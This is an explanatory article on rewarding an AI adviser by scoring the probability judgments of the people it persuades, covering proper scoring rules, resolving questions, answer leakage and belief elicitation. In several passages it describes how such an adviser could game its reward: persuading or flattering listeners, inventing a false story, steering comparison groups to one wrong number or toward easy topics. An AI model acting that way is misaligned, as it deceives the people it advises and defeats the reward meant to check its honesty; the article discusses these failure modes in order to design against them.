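# Scoring persuaded people's probability judgments with proper scoring rules

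## What is being scored, and why

Scoring persuaded people's probability judgments is a proposed way of rewarding an AI system that informs or advises people. Someone who has talked with the system, or read its text, states a probability for an event whose outcome will later become known. Once it is known, a proper scoring rule computes a score from the probability and the outcome, and that score determines the system's reward. Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting and statistics, where they grade forecasters on their own forecasts, but this proposal uses them to grade an AI on the forecasts of people it has influenced.

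Suppose a woman thinks a bill has a 40% chance of passing before the end of the year. After talking with an AI for ten minutes, she thinks it has a 70% chance. The AI, which is rewarded for its messages, is the *adviser*, and the woman is the *listener*. Her probability is p0 = 0.4 before the exchange and p1 = 0.7 after it. The adviser has its own probability, q, which it may or may not disclose. The outcome y is 1 if the bill passes before the end of the year and 0 if it does not.

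### What the adviser earns its reward for

A developer could reward the adviser for agreement, measured by the thirty points her estimate moved. The adviser would then get the same reward whether or not the bill passes, and would have got a larger one by pushing her to 95%. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe a training loop of this type, in which the reward depends on a later human decision, such as clicking on a headline, buying something or making a political donation. The system needs only to generate plausible statements and generalise about which ones score well. Evans and colleagues argue that this loop can produce falsehoods without anyone intending them.

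Rewarding AI assistants for users' approval has a similar defect. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a possible future in which assistants get their best feedback for giving compelling arguments for what the user already thinks and straw men for the other side, and so learn to give more of both. Instructing people or AI systems to win others over does not select for good arguments either. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of work on AI persuasion and deception, suggests that they would mix rational and manipulative means, and that the two may not always be clearly distinct. Selectively presenting true facts, for example, could count as either.

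Alternatively, the developer could reward the accuracy of the adviser's own stated confidence. If the adviser says "70%", the score compares 0.7 with the outcome, whether the listener misread the message, ignored it or overreacted to it. Evans and colleagues deliberately chose a main standard of this kind. Their standard, narrow truthfulness, depends on whether an AI's statements are true, regardless of how any particular listener reacts. They also want AI systems to be well calibrated, but they point out that a calibrated system could still assign 90% to each of ten statements, nine of them clear truths and one a falsehood chosen to deceive.

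A better calibrated adviser does not always make its listeners more accurate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) fitted a model of how people respond to advice, then used it to choose a distortion of the AI's stated confidence that would help them most. People's final answers were more accurate with the distorted figures than with the better calibrated ones. They were also more confident when correct, and the advice changed their judgments more often. The researchers suggest that advice is of little use to people until it reaches a certain level of confidence.

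The proposal rewards the accuracy of p1, the listener's later belief. Evans and colleagues give two reasons to be wary of judging an AI by its effects. A rule against *damaging* falsehoods would require someone to trace causes and consequences well beyond the statement, which takes a lot of work, and it would miss people who never realise they were deceived. The first objection is weak here, because one can record the listener's stated probability a minute after the conversation and then need only track what happens to the bill. The second still applies, because a listener may be misled about something nobody thought to ask her about.

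### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Most of the obvious ones reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's score equals the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she says 100%, her expected score rises to 0.70, so she does best by claiming to be certain.

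A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Let b be what a forecaster believes, r what she reports, and S(r, y) her score, with higher numbers better. The rule is *proper* if, for every b and every r,

b·S(b, 1) + (1 − b)·S(b, 0) ≥ b·S(r, 1) + (1 − b)·S(r, 0).

The left side is the score she expects if she reports her belief b, and the right side is the score she expects from any report r. The rule is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when r = b. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition for any number of possible answers, and this is the yes/no case. For a loss, where lower is better, the inequality reverses.

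Most work in this field uses two strictly proper rules. The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)². The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is minus infinity if that probability was zero. In the example of the listener and her bill, the two rules give these scores:

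| | Bill passes (y = 1) | Bill fails (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss at p0 = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Brier loss at p1 = 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Log score at p0 = 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Log score at p1 = 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 |

If the bill passes, the conversation cut her Brier loss by 0.27. If it fails, the conversation added 0.33.

The proof that the Brier loss is strictly proper takes two lines. A forecaster who believes b and reports r expects a loss of

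b(r − 1)² + (1 − b)r² = r² − 2br + b = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term does not depend on r, and the squared term is zero only when r = b.

The log score is also proper, because its expected value, b ln r + (1 − b) ln(1 − r), has slope b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r), which is positive below r = b and negative above it. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) gives a test that covers both rules. If f(x) is the reward when the forecaster gave probability x to what happened, a smooth rule of this form is proper exactly when f is increasing and x·f′(x) = (1 − x)·f′(1 − x) for every x. For the logarithm, both sides equal 1. For the paper's version of the quadratic rule, 2x − (x² + (1 − x)²), both sides equal 4x(1 − x). This version equals 1 minus twice the Brier loss.

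The signs in that last identity need care. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, notes that people easily confuse the Brier *score*, an error that should be low, with Brier's quadratic scoring *rule*, a reward that should be high. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the figures in the table for a yes/no question.

According to the same chapter, the log rule is more sensitive than the Brier rule at small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after a listener gave it a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%. Her Brier loss barely rises, from 0.980 to 0.998, but her log score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. Whether a developer wants this sensitivity depends on how much it matters that people tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

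The same algebra applies when the adviser is scored by the listener's Brier loss. If the adviser believes q and the listener ends at p1, the adviser's expected loss is (p1 − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when the listener ends up sharing the adviser's belief. With q = 0.7, moving her from 40% to 70% lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.21, even though the adviser sees a 30% chance that the bill will fail and the move will increase the loss. With q = 0.5, the same move raises the expected loss from 0.26 to 0.29, whereas a score based on agreement would reward the adviser equally in both cases.

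Under a proper scoring rule, an adviser scored on the listener's probability wants it to match the adviser's own, but the rule does not determine what the adviser should say to achieve that. If the listener starts at 40% and moves only halfway towards any figure she hears, an adviser who believes 70% must say 100% to bring her to 70%. A forecaster scored on her own report does not have this problem, because she states the scored number herself.

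Beliefs are scored as a fair stand-in for decisions, which are what matter. Band and colleagues considered rewarding a language model by the results of its users' decisions but judged those results too hard to collect. The Brier loss can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. Suppose that the bill would cost the listener's firm 1 unit if it passed, and that she can insure at a price t. She insures if p1 is above t. If she insures and the bill fails, she has wasted t. If she does not insure and it passes, she has lost 1 − t more than she needed to. Averaged over all prices from 0 to 1, each equally likely, this regret is (1 − p1)²/2 if the bill passes and p1²/2 if it fails, which is half the Brier loss. An adviser that lowers her Brier loss therefore lowers her average regret across a range of choices, without anyone having to know which choice she faces. A developer who knew the likely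 prices could weight them accordingly, which would give a different proper rule.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score on a single question is weak evidence about a listener or an adviser. Over many questions, two separate qualities contribute to a good score. *Calibration* is how well a person's stated probabilities match the frequencies of events, so that events she puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. *Discrimination*, often called resolution in the literature, is how far her probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster in effect sorts events into piles by how likely they look, which depends on discrimination, and then labels each pile with a probability, which depends on calibration.

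Suppose the listener considers a hundred bills, of which forty pass. If she says 40% every time, she is perfectly calibrated, but her judgments don't help anyone tell which bills will pass. Her average Brier loss is 0.24. Now suppose she gives fifty bills 70% and the rest 10%, and thirty-five of the first group and five of the second pass. She is still perfectly calibrated, but she also discriminates between likely and unlikely bills, and her average loss falls to 0.15. If she sorts the bills into the same groups but gives them 90% and 30%, she discriminates just as well, but her calibration is off by twenty points in each group and her loss is 0.19. The Brier loss reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration alone is a poor target because she can achieve it by saying 40% every time.

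An adviser may be able to improve the labels with only a word of caution, but improving the sorting takes information about the case, which can take work to find. Neyman and colleagues study this with a coin of unknown bias. A predictor must state tomorrow's chance of heads and may flip the coin today as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. If she never flips, her honest answer is one half. Under any strictly proper rule, one more flip raises her expected score, but how many flips are worth their cost depends on the rule. As c shrinks, her expected error falls in proportion to the fourth root of c, multiplied by a constant that differs between rules even after they are put on a common scale. Two proper rules may therefore elicit honest answers equally well but differ in how well they encourage research. An adviser deciding whether to read the committee minutes before it speaks faces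 much the same choice as the predictor.

### From forecasters to advisers

Brier (1950), who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for meteorologists. He began with the complaint that people had argued over how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, in good part because they could not agree on "a scale of goodness", and he proposed his squared-error score in response. Two years later the British statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in a paper on rational decisions. In 1971 the American statistician Leonard Savage published a general treatment of how to elicit a person's probabilities. In all three, the person who states the probability receives the score.

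Scoring an adviser by someone else's forecast is a much more recent idea, and the two texts from 2021 are more about why to do it than how. Barnes observed that it is far easier to scale up training for persuasion, where one can "just ask labellers if they were persuaded", than training for correct explanation, where domain experts have to check the content. Her recommendations include certifying models as truthful, writing better guides for the people who label training data, and building an AI tutor with good epistemics. Evans and colleagues explain the harm of falsehoods by their effect on listeners. Either listeners believe a false statement and their beliefs become less accurate, or they learn to distrust the AI and lose the benefit of its true statements too. Evans and colleagues add that the first point also holds for degrees of belief.

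They also raise the problem that once an AI understands a subject better than its evaluators do, the evaluators must either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept them, and let it lie freely. Scoring against outcomes helps because evaluators only need to know whether the bill passed, and don't have to understand the adviser's reasoning. This works only for questions that resolve, and scoring the adviser's own stated probability has the same advantage. But only a score on p1 also measures whether the knowledge reached the listener. Band and colleagues have come closest to building such a scheme. In what they call linguistic calibration, they trained a language model on the log score of a reader's forecast.

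A working scheme needs questions that will resolve, a way to get listeners to report their beliefs honestly before and after the exchange, a reward based on the score, and a check that honest advice earns the highest reward. The developer must then train the adviser, in practice mostly against a model that stands in for the listener. After that, the developer must test the adviser on real people's forecasts and keep auditing it for ways of gaming the score.

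## Choosing questions that resolve

The listener can supply p1, but scoring it also requires the actual outcome, y. Without y, the developer could only compare p1 with somebody's opinion, and if that opinion were the adviser's own q, the reward would again measure persuasion. The scheme therefore needs *resolving questions*, whose answers a stated source will settle at a stated time.

### Turning a claim into a question

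Nobody can score "the economy will weaken". Growth that slows from 3% to 2% might count as weakening, and so might a rise in unemployment during a boom. A version that someone could score is:

> Will the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's first published estimate of real GDP growth for the first quarter of 2027 be below zero? If the Bureau publishes no estimate by 30 June 2027, the question is void.

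The question has a threshold, a source and a date. It specifies the *first* estimate because the Bureau revises its figures, and two honest people could otherwise resolve the question differently. The answer must also be unavailable to both the adviser and the listener when they talk. In January 2027 they can only reason about the figure, but once the Bureau has published it, a good score shows only that one of them looked it up.

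A clause about voiding is useful because some questions turn out to be impossible to resolve. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that AI agents wrote in autumn 2025 and resolved the following January. An expert checked a random hundred and found three that should have been void. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figure for the other two. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions were void, compared with about 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

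The expert also found that the agents had resolved four of the hundred questions wrongly, including two they should have voided. Such errors change what the reward encourages. Suppose the record is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. An event that happens 99% of the time will then appear in the record about 94% of the time (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941), and the adviser will earn the most reward on average by persuading its listeners that the probability is 94%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, similarly point out that a forecaster facing such errors can improve her log score by making her extreme probabilities less extreme. This matters most when the developer wants people to distinguish small risks from tiny ones.

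A precise question can also exclude outcomes the listener had in mind. A recession that begins in April 2027 would not count, although she would surely say the economy had weakened. Several narrow questions, on unemployment and business failures as well as GDP, would cover more of what she meant.

### Where questions come from

A developer has four main sources to choose from.

| Source | Wait for the outcome | Realism | Risk of a leaked answer |
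|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with known answers | None | Low | High, since either party may know the answer or search for it |
| Live market or tournament questions | Days to years | High, on the topics forecasters like | None before the event, but the crowd's forecast is public |
| Resolved questions, replayed with old information | None | High for a model, low for a person who remembers the events | High |
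| Questions a model writes from news | Weeks or months for future events, none for past ones | Depends on the filtering | Low for future events, high for past ones |

Trivia questions, such as those in the TriviaQA set on which Band and colleagues trained their model, are easy to get in large numbers. But the adviser can often recall the answer, so it gets little practice at conveying that a bill has a 70% chance of passing when nobody could honestly give a more certain forecast.

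Live questions come from tournaments and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. These sources cover topics unevenly. Paleka and colleagues point out that Polymarket, a large market, leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while users of Manifold, another market, ask questions such as whether they will go to the gym today. Of the 6,402 questions they counted in ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts.

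Using questions that have already resolved removes the wait for an outcome. For *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. They fixed a series of past dates for each event. At each date, a model can search only the articles published up to then, and it gives a probability for each possible answer, which is scored immediately against the recorded outcome. Later models can be tested on the same questions with the same evidence. Events from June 2025 to February 2026 are used for training and those from March to May 2026 for testing. All twelve models they tested did worse than the market prices of the time. The best model had a Brier loss of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. Both figures are higher than they would otherwise be because this version of the loss adds up the errors for every possible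 answer.

Replayed questions, which ask about past events, work for a model whose knowledge stops before those events, but a person who read the news in March 2026 cannot forget the outcomes reported then. They therefore suit a *simulated listener*, a model that stands in for a person during training. For real people, the developer needs questions about events that are still undecided, or about past events so obscure that hardly anyone heard how they ended.

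Generated questions can be about past or future events. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used past events in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and a second model's checks, followed by simpler filters, cut them to 52,183. One sample question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, with an official announcement from parliament as the source and a full name as the answer. They preferred names to yes/no answers because a model that reasons badly still has an even chance of getting a yes/no question right, and when it does, training reinforces the bad reasoning.

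Bosse and colleagues used questions about future events. Their agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents removed any that were ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. The agents needed live web access, because without it models wrote plausible questions whose answers were already known, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026. Stronger models scored better on the finished set, with a Brier loss of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the questions do seem to measure forecasting ability. However, only 29% of them resolved yes, so an adviser could move every listener from 50% to 30% and cut the average loss from 0.25 to 0.21 without knowing anything about any case. A developer should either balance the yes and no outcomes or compare the adviser with someone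 who always states the base rate.

### How answers leak into replayed questions

The choice of questions can give away their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no from the test date and the fact that the question has already resolved. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

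Questions written from old news can also be easy to guess, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in a published set was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. On yes/no questions from this set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. Sometimes the wording contains the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model without removing such hints, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for shortcuts.

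Search engines can also leak answers, since pages change after their stated publication date and today's ranking reflects what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American electoral procedure, a link few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster* how a harmless-looking search for analysis of Google's share price can return an article that reveals whether the price later reached $190. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information. An archive of news saved at the time is safer than a live search engine, and Chandak and colleagues also withheld all articles from the month before each question resolved.

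The model's own memory is harder to control. Developers publish a training cutoff date as guidance for users, but some models appear to have information about later events. Training can also leak answers from one question to another. An adviser trained on a question about who won an election has a large hint when the next question is about who won the primary. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues warn that training then covers only short-range predictions.

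Even a small leak of the outcome can greatly reduce the loss. Suppose an honest forecast would be 60%, the event happened, and a faint memory of it moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%. The Brier loss falls by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the distance to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the loss, so even w = 0.3 removes about half. An adviser trained on leaky questions would learn that sounding certain improves its score, and would keep sounding certain on live questions, where it has no memory of the outcome.

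The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only events that resolved after the models' cutoffs and so could not have been memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff. The usual check therefore can neither prove leakage nor rule it out. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Developers can therefore use replayed questions if they have such a comparison.

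### When the outcome is six months away

If the developer wants to train on live questions like the one about the bill, and the outcomes will arrive in six months, it could save the conversations and compute the rewards then. But the adviser will have changed by then, and the scores will be for messages it might no longer write. Chandak and colleagues consider waiting too slow for training, and Ye and colleagues call training on live questions impractical for the same reason.

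If the developer asks new questions every week, outcomes also arrive every week after the first six months. The developer can also store the evidence available on the day it asks each question, so that a later version of the adviser can write new messages from it. Bosse and colleagues did something similar with forecasters. Their agents gathered evidence in October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out near the end of the year, made its forecasts from that evidence. However, this turns live questions into replayed ones, and a newer model may have read about the outcome in training. The developer could instead use only questions that resolve within days, but skill at explaining next week's events may not carry over to next year's.

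The developer could instead use an interim answer, such as the market price m on the day of the conversation, and score the listener by (p1 − m)², because prices are much less noisy than outcomes. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time, and one adviser leaves its listeners at 70% while another leaves them at 60%. The first adviser's Brier loss is lower by 0.07 when the event happens and higher by 0.13 when it does not, so its average lead is only 0.01. That lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. If the market price is 70% on every question, the first adviser leads by 0.01 on each one.

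Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise hurts training. He trained a small model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. When the reward depended on closeness to the true answer, the model was right about 75% of the time after training. When he randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, so that 70, for example, became 100 with 70% probability, the model was right only about 65% of the time, slightly less often than a model rewarded just for using the correct format. On real events, the models he trained on final outcomes came to answer 50% to everything. Models he trained on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions came closer to those prices than a much larger model did.

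This evidence supports prices less than it seems to, because Levy measured success by closeness to market prices. His results therefore do not show that the models predicted events any better. He also says in a later note that a flaw in his training method weakens his results for outcomes, and others have since linked that flaw to overconfidence. Chandak and colleagues avoided the flaw, trained on outcomes, and produced a small model that rivalled much larger ones in accuracy and calibration.

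The main drawback of using market prices is that they discourage the adviser from sharing information the market lacks. Suppose the adviser has read the committee minutes and correctly believes that the bill has an 80% chance, while the market price implies 60%. A reward based on the price is highest if the listener ends at 60%, so it penalizes the adviser for telling her what the minutes say. Her expected Brier loss is 0.20 at 60%, compared with 0.16 at 80%. The adviser could also earn the maximum reward by quoting the price, which anyone can look up. Crowd forecasts from a tournament have the same two defects. On 1,610 forecasts, Alur and colleagues' system did worse than the market, with a loss of 0.126 against 0.111, but combining the two did better than the market alone. The system must have had some information that was missing from the price, and training on prices would tend to remove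 it.

A market price from a few weeks *after* the conversation would be a better interim answer. Neither party can look it up during the conversation, and traders may have read the minutes by then. The adviser still gets no credit for anything the market has not discovered by that date, so the developer should replace these provisional scores with scores based on the actual outcomes as they become known.

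### Substitutes for a missing outcome

Some factual questions, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, will resolve too late to be useful or will never resolve. Researchers have devised several ways to pay people for answering such questions based on how their answers compare with other people's. The crudest is to pay two people when their answers agree, but this draws out only what both know they have in common.

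*Reciprocal scoring* splits forecasters with good track records into two groups and rewards each person more the closer she comes to the other group's median forecast. If she expects that group to work hard and be accurate, her best guess at their median is her best guess at the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions that did resolve. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes using the method for long-range risks.

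Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast, can fail in two ways. First, everyone could win the prize by answering zero without doing any work, unless they know that at least one participant will do the work properly. Second, a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know does best to ignore it, because the other team has probably not read it. To address this second problem, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

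*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, asks people what they observed, for example whether a product worked. From each person's report, the organiser calculates how likely another person is to report the same, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the other person's report. The organiser pays people for reports that help predict other reports. To do this, the organiser has to know how one person's experience relates to another's.

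The *Bayesian truth serum* (Prelec, 2004) does not require that knowledge. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, and people also score points for accurate predictions. Suppose a group of engineers all predict that 15% of them will call a dam unsafe, and 30% do. Those who said "unsafe" score ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for their answer, and the rest score ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. It assumes that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so a person should expect her honest answer to be the one that exceeds its predicted share. The proof requires a large group whose members started from the same assumptions.

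Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome. Traders state probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones, and after each report there is a small chance that the market closes. If r is the last trader's probability, a trader who moved the market from a to b earns

r·ln(b/a) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

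This is the expected improvement in the log score if r is right, so traders are paid for moving the market towards its final price. The last few traders get a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone is rational, starts from the same assumptions and has information that is independent of the others' given the true answer. The last trader must also have enough information that the trader being paid lacked. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes ordinary markets that pay out at their own final price as bubbles with no underlying value, but treats this design as a form of peer prediction.

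In all of these methods, agreement can substitute for the true outcome only when the people used for comparison are well informed and form their views independently. An adviser that talks to both groups of forecasters undermines that independence, because it can bring them all to the same wrong number and collect the full reward. The comparison group must therefore have had no contact with the adviser or anything it wrote, but it may then lack information the adviser found, like the forecasters who could not read the article. Giving the group the adviser's sources without its arguments would help with both problems. These methods were also designed to pay people for their own reports, so the developer should first test any substitute on questions that do resolve, to see whether it ranks advisers in the same order as scoring against the outcomes does.

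### What resolvable questions leave out

Much useful advice is conditional, and a conditional prediction can be scored only if its condition is met. Suppose an adviser tells a listener that her boiler will probably fail this winter unless she has it serviced. If she believes this, she has it serviced, and her judgment about what would have happened otherwise can't be scored. The developer can score only the listeners who ignored the warning. Similarly, predictions about the effects of a policy or treatment can't be scored if nobody adopts the policy or takes the treatment.

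Even when the condition occurs, the outcome does not show whether one thing caused another. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster might rightly predict *more* deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying, and still be sure that mandates save lives. To learn about cause, one has to ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and all else stayed the same. Only one of the two cases, with or without the mandate, can occur, so Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring for such questions.

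The score also doesn't measure whether an adviser's explanation is true. Two advisers might both persuade the listener that the bill has a 70% chance of passing, one by describing the real state of the negotiations and the other by inventing a story about the chairman. They would earn the same reward on that question. Asking her more questions about the negotiations would help to distinguish the advisers, provided they cannot steer her towards easier topics. No outcome can settle whether the bill *ought* to pass, because that is a value judgment.

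## Getting people to report what they believe

A developer can't observe a listener's beliefs, so it has to ask her for a probability and base the adviser's reward on her answer. This rewards the adviser for the accuracy of her beliefs only if she reports them honestly.

Suppose the adviser tells the listener that the bill has an 80% chance of passing and gives no reasons. She still thinks the chance is 50%, but when asked, she says "80%" out of politeness or because she thinks it is the expected answer. If 80% is correct, the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.16, whereas it would have been 0.25 if she had reported her real belief. She also won't act on the number. If her firm could insure against the bill at a price of 0.6 per unit of coverage, she would decline, although anyone who believed 80% would buy. The developer is then scoring the adviser's own forecast, repeated by the listener,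 and the adviser has no incentive to explain anything.

Repeating the adviser's number is not always a fault, because the listener may have good grounds to trust it. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's teaching slides on experimental economics, defines belief in a way that distinguishes believing a number from only repeating it. Believing that an event has an 80% chance means being indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and having an 80% chance of the same prize. The developer could therefore offer a listener who says "80%" a choice between $8 if the bill passes and a 65% chance of $8, both paid on the same day. She will bet on the bill if she believes her number and take the 65% chance if she was only repeating it.

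### Before, after and later

The first measurement, p0, should come before the adviser's first message and use the exact wording of the resolving question. Without it, the adviser would get credit for a 70% estimate that the listener already held from following the bill closely. Asking her afterwards how much her estimate changed is a poor substitute, because people tend to report how strongly they hold the view now.

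In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), American participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side, usually over four turns, and participants rated the claim again after each of its messages and at the end. A control group rated the same sort of claim but chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The people GPT-5 argued with moved significantly further than the control group, whether they typed, spoke aloud or discussed a decision of their own. A developer needs a control group too, because answers drift even without persuasion. For example, a listener who carelessly says 95% the first time will probably say less the second time.

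The ratings between messages showed two patterns. Of 84 people, 44 hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side on average. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back, ending about 44 points closer. A developer who measured p1 halfway through would therefore overstate the effect on some listeners. But Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to settle on an answer. To find out whether asking for p0 affects p1, the developer could skip the first question for a random share of listeners and compare the two groups' average p1.

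People rated how much they agreed with mostly subjective claims, so the ratings show how to take the measurements but not whether anyone became more accurate. A person can rate their agreement with a claim about social media at 70 out of 100 without thinking anything has a 70% chance of happening.

A third party should ask for p1, on a separate screen or in person, once the adviser has left the conversation. If the adviser asks, it can suggest the answer ("so you'd now say about 80%?"), and some people will find it awkward to disagree. The third party can also ask a related question for which the adviser gave no number, such as whether the bill will pass by the end of October. A listener who has absorbed the adviser's reasons can work out an answer, but one who has only memorised "80%" has to rely on her old view.

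Asking again a week later shows how much of the change has lasted. Suppose talking to the adviser moved someone from 40% to 70%, which is the correct probability, and she has since slipped back to 50%. Two thirds of the movement is gone, but more than half of the benefit remains, because her expected Brier loss fell from 0.30 to 0.21 and has risen only to 0.25. News may also have changed her mind. The developer can allow for this by asking the same question, on the same two dates, of people who never spoke to the adviser. The delay matters little when the outcome is months away.

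Moore and colleagues did not follow their participants up, but they cite evidence from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) that the effects of AI persuasion can last for weeks. In that study, people talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. This is encouraging evidence that the effects last, but a belief about a past conspiracy is unlike a forecast, which people should revise as news comes in. A lasting change can also be a bad one, since someone misled by an adviser may still be misled when her belief is measured again.

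### Paying the listener

The simplest arrangement is to pay the listener a flat fee for taking part. This gives her no reason to lie, but also no reason to think hard or to avoid repeating what she has just heard.

The developer could instead pay her a proper score of her own, for example $100 × (1 − (p1 − y)²). If she cares only about her average winnings, she does best by reporting her belief. But most people dislike risk. If she believes 80% and says so, she gets $96 if the bill passes and only $36 if it fails, whereas saying 50% guarantees her $75. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her winnings, her best report is about 74%. Healy attributes two remedies to Savage: keeping the stakes small, or paying in chances of winning a prize instead of money.

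Under the second remedy, now known as the binarized scoring rule, a person wins a fixed prize if her error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing (Hossain and Okui, 2013, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*). If she says 80% and the bill passes, her squared error is 0.04, and a random number between 0 and 1 will exceed it 96% of the time. Because she can only win or not win, she should maximise her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed Hossain and Okui's comparison of this rule with the ordinary quadratic one, using separate groups of people for each rule.

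For a listener who believes 80%, the lottery works out as follows:

| She reports | Chance of the prize if the bill passes | Chance if it fails | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A participant who believes a bill has an 80% chance of passing is most likely to win the $8 prize if she reports 80%, but only by a small margin. Reporting 70% lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, an expected loss of 8 cents. It also raises her chance of winning if the bill fails, from 36% to 51%, and she may think that is worth the loss.

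Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people take that bargain. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn, rather than a blue one, had been selected, then asked them for that chance. The correct answer was on the screen, so any other answer was a false report. Each student did this in ten rounds with an $8 prize at stake. Everyone read that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, but the groups, of about 60 students each, learned different amounts about the payment:

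| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
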